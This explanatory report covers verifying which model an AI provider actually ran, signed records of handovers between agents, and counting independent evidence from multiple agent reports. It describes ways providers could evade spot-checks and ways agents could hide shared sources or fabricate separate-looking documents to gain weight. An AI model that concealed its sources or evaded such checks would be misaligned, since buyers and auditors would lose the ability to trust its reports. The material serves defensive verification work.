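By default, FlashProve-Next draws 105 samples from each of three pools, which cover processing the input, generating the answer and choosing the tokens. If half of a pool is wrong, 30 samples would miss the problem about once in a billion attempts, but Song allows for a provider that makes up to 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service. With 105 samples, that provider's overall chance of escaping detection is at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, less than one in a trillion. Other parts of the proof have a similar allowance for error. If the client supplies the random seed after the provider has sealed its record, 51 samples per pool are enough for a weaker guarantee, with a chance of error below one in a million. The 450-second proof used this version.

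These guarantees apply only once half of the work in a pool is wrong. Under the default thresholds, every answer can have just under half of its computation or just under half of its tokens wrong and still count as acceptable. Such answers would still usually fail the check, because a single bad sample makes the proof fail. A provider with a tenth of a pool wrong would get through 105 samples only about once in 64,000 attempts. But a provider that can easily make that many attempts might accept those odds, and the formal guarantee doesn't rule this out.

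Song defends the thresholds by arguing that common ways of saving money change most of the computation. Using another model makes nearly every piece wrong. Storing all the weights less precisely does too, if the pieces that depend on those weights are counted. A provider that mixed in 49% of tokens from a cheaper model would have to keep both models loaded. Buyers can choose a stricter limit, but lowering it to 10% requires 691 samples per pool and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

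The rounding margins create a smaller gap. FlashProve-Next calculates how far rounding could shift each operation's result in an honest run, rather than taking a threshold from past runs. With the right settings, none of 392,928 pieces from two small models fell outside the margins. But 2,268 of 3,024 tested results from two operations fell outside them under a common default in PyTorch, a machine learning library, so an honest provider that carelessly kept the default could fail the check.

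When a prompt is very long, at 32,768 tokens, a provider could also skip up to 33 to 37% of the computation and stay within the margins if it knew which earlier tokens mattered least. No practical method is known to reach that limit, but the possibility means that a proof for long documents may need tighter margins.

### Limits of a valid proof

A commitment identifies a set of weights, not a product name. A provider could commit to a small model, call it by the name of a large one, and produce valid proofs for every answer. The buyer therefore needs to get the commitment from the model's developer, through a channel that a reseller can't alter. A reseller without the weights can't make the proof itself, but it can pass on one from the developer.

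Gong, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a valid proof also may not show that the provider put in the advertised effort. A proof doesn't show that the translation is correct, either. The right model can still translate "may" as "must", and the client with the disputed contract could then prove only which model made the mistake.

### Matching the method to the job

Few buyers need to check every answer, because the spot-check formula works for whole answers too. Suppose the translation firm buys 3,000 translations a month, and the provider uses a cheaper model for a tenth of them. If the provider seals a record of every answer before the firm chooses 30 at random, the firm has a 96% chance of picking at least one substituted answer. A full replay or proof of that answer would then almost certainly expose the substitution. If proving an answer takes 103 times as much computation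 as producing it, proving 1% of answers would roughly double the provider's total computation, while proving all of them would multiply it by more than a hundred.

Checking a random sample protects the firm against a provider that cheats regularly, but not against one that uses a different model only for the year's most valuable contract. For that contract, the firm should ask for evidence in advance, because a provider that kept no seed, signature or sealed record can't create reliable ones after a dispute begins.

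| Situation | Suitable method | Whom the buyer trusts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, low stakes | Tests on the text, with an occasional replay at temperature zero | Nobody, if the buyer has its own copy of the model | A small batch of requests |
| Open weights, high stakes | Replay with a shared seed, for every important answer and a random sample of the rest | Nobody, or an auditor if the buyer has no GPU | One pass through the model per answer checked |
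| Closed weights, low stakes | Buying from the developer, or comparing a reseller's text with the official API | The developer | The official price, or a batch of reference answers |
| Closed weights, high stakes | A signature on each answer from an attested server | The chip manufacturer and whoever inspected the program | About 3 to 15% of throughput in the H100 tests |
| Closed weights, high stakes, and no trust in the chip manufacturer | Zero-knowledge proofs for selected answers, if the provider offers them | Whoever vouches that the commitment belongs to the named model | About 100 times the cost of the answer in the 0.6-billion-parameter test |

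## Recording outsourced work and counting independent contributions

Proving which model produced an answer covers only one step of a job that several companies may share. Suppose a client hires a translation firm's agent, A, to translate a contract for water pumps. A hires another company's agent, B, for the technical annex, and B sends the annex to a model through a reseller. The translation gives a pressure limit of 16 bar instead of 10, a pump bursts, and each company blames another.

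*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a similar dispute. A traveller asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The request went through the traveller's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent. Without linked records, the traveller can't tell which agent is at fault.

### A signed record for each handover

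For the pump contract, the records could look like this:

| Handover | Input | Output | Time | Payment | Subcontractor | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client hires A | Contract and annex | Full translation | 9:00 to 14:00 | $300 | B | Client and A |
| A hires B | Annex | Translated annex | 9:20 to 11:00 | $80 | The reseller | A and B |
| B calls the reseller | Annex and B's instructions | The model's reply | 9:31 to 9:33 | $0.50 | Whoever runs the model | B and the reseller |

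Both parties sign the input, price and deadline when they agree on the job, and the supplier signs the output on delivery. The records can contain hashes of the texts, so an outsider can check them without reading the contract. Each record includes a hash of the one before it, so if A later altered the client's order, the hash in the next record would no longer match.

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of this kind for agents that pass a task along. The client's signed order lists the agents that may work on the task and sets a deadline. An agent refuses the task if the sender isn't on the list or someone has changed the deadline.

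Both sides need to sign a hire because either company's key could be stolen. If B's signature were enough, a thief with B's key could produce a record in which A appears to have hired B. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, tested a format that requires both signatures and found that it rejected a false hire of this kind. The format added about 42 milliseconds to a task that took 771 milliseconds without records. But A has to be online to sign, and the hire fails if it isn't.

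The last record, a signed receipt from the service that an agent calls, is the hardest to get. Figuera (2026) argues in *Notarized Agents* that the service should sign the receipt because an operator can edit its own agent's log. The receipt contains the time, whether the call succeeded, and hashes of the input and output. The service encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds, but services have little reason to issue them, and Figuera reported that adoption was zero in May 2026.

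### What a signature proves

B's signature on the annex shows that someone with B's key released exactly that text. In Liu and Yu's design, the software that hosts an agent signs whatever the agent releases, including text an attacker tricked the agent into writing. The signature establishes who vouched for the annex, which is often what a client needs for a claim. But B can sign someone else's work as its own, so the signature doesn't establish who translated the annex.

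The reseller's signature has the same limit. It can show that the reseller returned "16 bar" in reply to a document that had "10 bar", which would clear B of introducing the mistake. If the reseller names a model on the receipt, the client still needs the tests or proofs from the previous two sections to check that claim.

An operator that owns both the hiring agent and the hired agent can sign both sides of a hire that never took place. Liu and Yu exclude this case, and their method also relies on a registry that doesn't let attackers enrol themselves. A marketplace therefore has to know who owns the two agents before it treats their signatures as independent.

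### When a record is missing

If A has no signed record of hiring B, the client can still hold A responsible for the translation it delivered and signed. But A will struggle to recover the money from B, because A can't show that the wrong limit came from B. If the reseller's receipt is missing, B has the same problem. So the loss will probably stay with the last company whose signature the others can produce, even if the mistake happened further down the chain.

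A damaged record may not show which of two agents is at fault. If agent B rejects a task because agent A's signature is invalid, an auditor can't tell whether A sent a bad message or B is accusing A falsely. Laws and colleagues therefore name both as suspects. If an agent signed something that breaks the rules, such as an altered deadline, they name only that agent.

When misconduct leaves every signature valid, their auditor uses a language model to identify the responsible agent from the records. Across all the attacks they tested, the auditor identified the right agent 98% of the time. But this analysis assumes that an attack took place, so its result is a reason to investigate an agent but not enough to punish one. The researchers also assumed that malicious agents don't work together, which is a poor assumption where one operator can run several of them.

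Some missing records leave no visible gap. *HDP* (2026), a proposed format for recording who authorised an agent's actions, numbers the handovers and treats a missing number as a violation, which reveals a deleted entry. But if B secretly passes the annex to agent C and signs C's translation, the numbering remains complete. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that systems built from different companies' software can't always force every participant to sign.

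Records also have to match across companies. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no standard that would make three companies' logs consistent or even compatible in format. They cite a survey in which only 24.4% of organisations had full visibility of communication between their agents. IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, the proposal behind the exploratory session in November, aims to define common audit records.

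### When several reports contain one piece of evidence

A client might give several agents the same question, such as whether a supplier will go bankrupt, instead of dividing a job among them. Suppose three agents report that it will. The client has much more evidence if one read the supplier's audited accounts, another had payment data from its banks, and a third interviewed its creditors than if all three summarised the same credit report in different words.

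Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the question beyond the reports already held. In symbols,

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

Θ is the unknown answer, R is the set of reports already held and Z is the new report. The expression on the left measures how much Z would reduce the uncertainty about Θ for someone who already had R and reasoned perfectly. If it is zero, Z shouldn't change that person's opinion.

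The definition of an epistemic Sybil doesn't depend on who wrote the report or whether they meant to deceive. An honest agent's summary of a credit report is an epistemic Sybil for a client who has the full text, but it may be valuable to a client who has no other information. One operator can also run two agents that contribute separate evidence if they examine different sources.

### Why the reports alone cannot reveal this

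Suppose bankruptcy is as likely as not before any reports arrive, and each report is right 70% of the time. Two reports predict bankruptcy. If the second is a copy of the first, the probability of bankruptcy is still 70%. If the two are independent, it rises to

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5%

The client sees the same two reports in both cases, so any method that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both. That answer will be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them. Choosing the midpoint between 70% and 84.5% makes the error equal in the two cases.

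Similar wording may be a useful clue that analyses have a common source, but comparing wording can't establish whether they are independent. Two analysts with separate evidence can both write "the supplier will probably default by June", and an agent can rewrite one analysis in twenty different styles.

Reports that share a source aren't always redundant, either, because a second reader may notice a footnote that the first one missed. But no number of agents can get more information from the credit report than it contains. If the credit agency made a mistake, all of them will start from that mistake.

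### An experiment with more than 20,000 model calls

Bara tested this with a small language model that read memos about invented companies. Each memo gave one division's quarterly revenue, a second division's revenue as a percentage of the first's, and a third's as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to combine these into a total. The memos' figures differed slightly from the company's true revenue, so each total the model reported could contain both the memo's error and mistakes the model made in reading it.

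For each company, Bara combined the reports into a revenue estimate with a 95% interval, which should contain the true figure 95% of the time. With one report per company, the intervals contained it 94.0% of the time. When Bara treated 32 reports on the same memo as independent, this fell to 26.3%.

The interval had become far too narrow because the calculation treated every report as new evidence. Going from one report to 32 reduced the standard deviation of the error only from about 96 to 87, for companies with an average revenue of around 500.

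In a second test, Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. Coverage rose from 0.400 with one memo to 0.927 with 16 separate memos, where it equaled the coverage of a method that knew which reports shared a memo. So having many reports did not reduce coverage when each one had its own source.

Knowing the sources helped a lot but didn't fully correct the intervals when many reports shared a memo. Coverage still fell as low as 0.850, because the method treated the model's mistakes as independent each time the model read the same memo. The mistakes in repeated readings had a correlation of 0.719. When Bara corrected for this with a correlation measured on other companies, coverage returned to between 0.940 and 0.953. Bara decided to test this correction after seeing the simpler method fail, so it should be tested again.

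Another test examined the common defence of grouping reports with similar text and counting each group once. Each company had four reports, based on either one memo or four. A program then replaced the explanations with similar or different wording and left the estimates unchanged. Changing the wording changed the average number of groups by 1.425. Using four memos instead of one changed it by only 0.040, which could have been chance.

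At every similarity threshold, the tool either wrongly merged at least 84.6% of the pairs from different memos with similar wording, or wrongly separated at least 84.6% of the pairs from the same memo with different wording. Bara designed the wording to mislead the tool, so ordinary reports may be easier to sort. All these experiments used only one small model and one type of document.

### How many independent reports a group is worth

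The size of the overlap can be calculated if one knows how strongly the errors are correlated. Suppose each report's error has variance v, and any two errors have correlation r. The average of m such reports has an error variance of

v(1 + r(m − 1)) / m

The average of n independent reports has an error variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reports:

n = m / (1 + r(m − 1))

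With 32 reports and a correlation of 0.7, this is 32/(1 + 0.7 × 31) = 32/22.7, or about 1.4.

| Correlation | 4 reports count as | 32 reports count as | Upper limit for any number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 32 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correlation has to include every error the reports share. Bara's figure of 0.719 covers only mistakes in reading. The reports also share the memo's own error, which raises the total correlation to about 0.81, so the 32 reports in the experiment are equivalent to about 1.2 independent reports. Treating all 32 as independent would make the stated uncertainty about five times too small, which is close to what Bara measured.

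The formula assumes that all the reports are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. If ten agents read one memo and an eleventh reads a separate one, it is better to apply the formula to each group separately. With a correlation of 0.8 among the ten, they count as about 1.2 reports and the eleventh counts as one. A simple average would give the first memo 91% of the weight, while weighting the groups by these counts gives it about 55%.

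Bara shows that the formula is exact when errors follow a normal distribution. The model's reading errors weren't quite normally distributed, since 1.2% were more than three standard deviations from the average, compared with an expected 0.27%. The formula applies to numerical estimates, so a client can't use the result directly in a majority vote.

The main practical difficulty is finding r. A client can estimate it by giving the agents questions with known answers and measuring how often they make the same mistakes, but the result may not hold for a different subject. Agents that use the same model can make related mistakes even if they read different documents, because they share whatever the model learned in training.

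### Paying groups instead of names

Counting by source can also change who gets paid. A common way to divide a dataset's value among its contributors is the Shapley value, which pays each one the average amount its data adds over all the orders in which the contributors could have joined. Suppose A has English sentences and B has their French translations, and the data is worth $1,000 together but nothing apart. Whoever joins last adds the full $1,000, and each is last in one of the two possible orders, so each gets $500.

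If A splits its sentences between two names, there are three contributors, each equally likely to be last, so each gets $333 and A collects $667. With ten names, A would collect $909. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proves that no system can pay every name its exact Shapley value and also remove the gain from splitting.

One proposed solution is to calculate payments for groups of related data instead. The buyer looks for evidence that items belong together, such as a common source or nearly identical content, and keeps only one of any exact copies. It then calculates what each group is worth and divides that amount among the names in the group. If the evidence puts A's two names in the same group, A again gets $500 in total.

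In a simulated market with eight providers, one provider copied data and spread it over two names. It earned 1.74 times its honest income under ordinary Shapley payments, but 0.96 times with grouping by source or similarity. A provider that divided its data among three names with no overlap still earned 1.61 times its honest income, about the same as without grouping. Only grouping by the true owner removed that gain, so the buyer still needs a way to link names to their owner, such as a verified company.

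A buyer who groups too freely may put two independent providers in one group. If the buyer then splits their payment equally by name, either provider can take more by adding names. In one test with many such mistakes, the attacker earned 2.46 times its honest income, more than it would have without any grouping. A similarity threshold of 0.95 worked for a set of images but failed for news articles, where 0.90 worked.

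### What a buyer should ask agents to disclose

A buyer who wants several opinions on one question should ask for the following with each report:

- every document and dataset the agent used, with its date and a hash, and every other agent's report that it read;
- the model and version, and any reseller through which the agent reached it;
- every subcontractor, with a record of the hire signed by both sides;
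- the agent's operator, and any owner it shares with the other agents working on the question;
- who or what checked the result. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) proposes labels for this that range from "unverified" to "human_verified", along with references to the evidence.

The buyer can also have each agent submit a hash of its report before any of them sees the others' work. This prevents an agent from copying another's report and presenting it as its own, though agents with the same operator can still share their work beforehand.

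Signing these disclosures would make agents answerable for false ones, but wouldn't ensure that the disclosures are true. Bara points out that if independent evidence gets more weight, agents gain by hiding what they have in common. An agent can leave the credit report off its list and cite the newspaper articles that quoted the report. Several agents can also create documents that look like separate sources. Making truthful disclosure the best policy for agents remains an open problem.

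An honest list of sources may be incomplete too, because two articles can rely on the same press release without mentioning it. Some sources have good reason to stay secret, so a journalist may want to show that two reports come from different people without naming either. Bara suggests that a cryptographic proof might establish this, but leaves the design to future work. Such a proof could show that two lists don't overlap, but not that either list is complete.

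When the buyer has access to the evidence, it can rely less on disclosure by dividing the sources among the agents itself. It could give one agent the supplier's accounts, another the payment data and a third the interview notes. If the question matters enough, it could also have each agent use a different model, so they are less likely to misread their documents in the same way.
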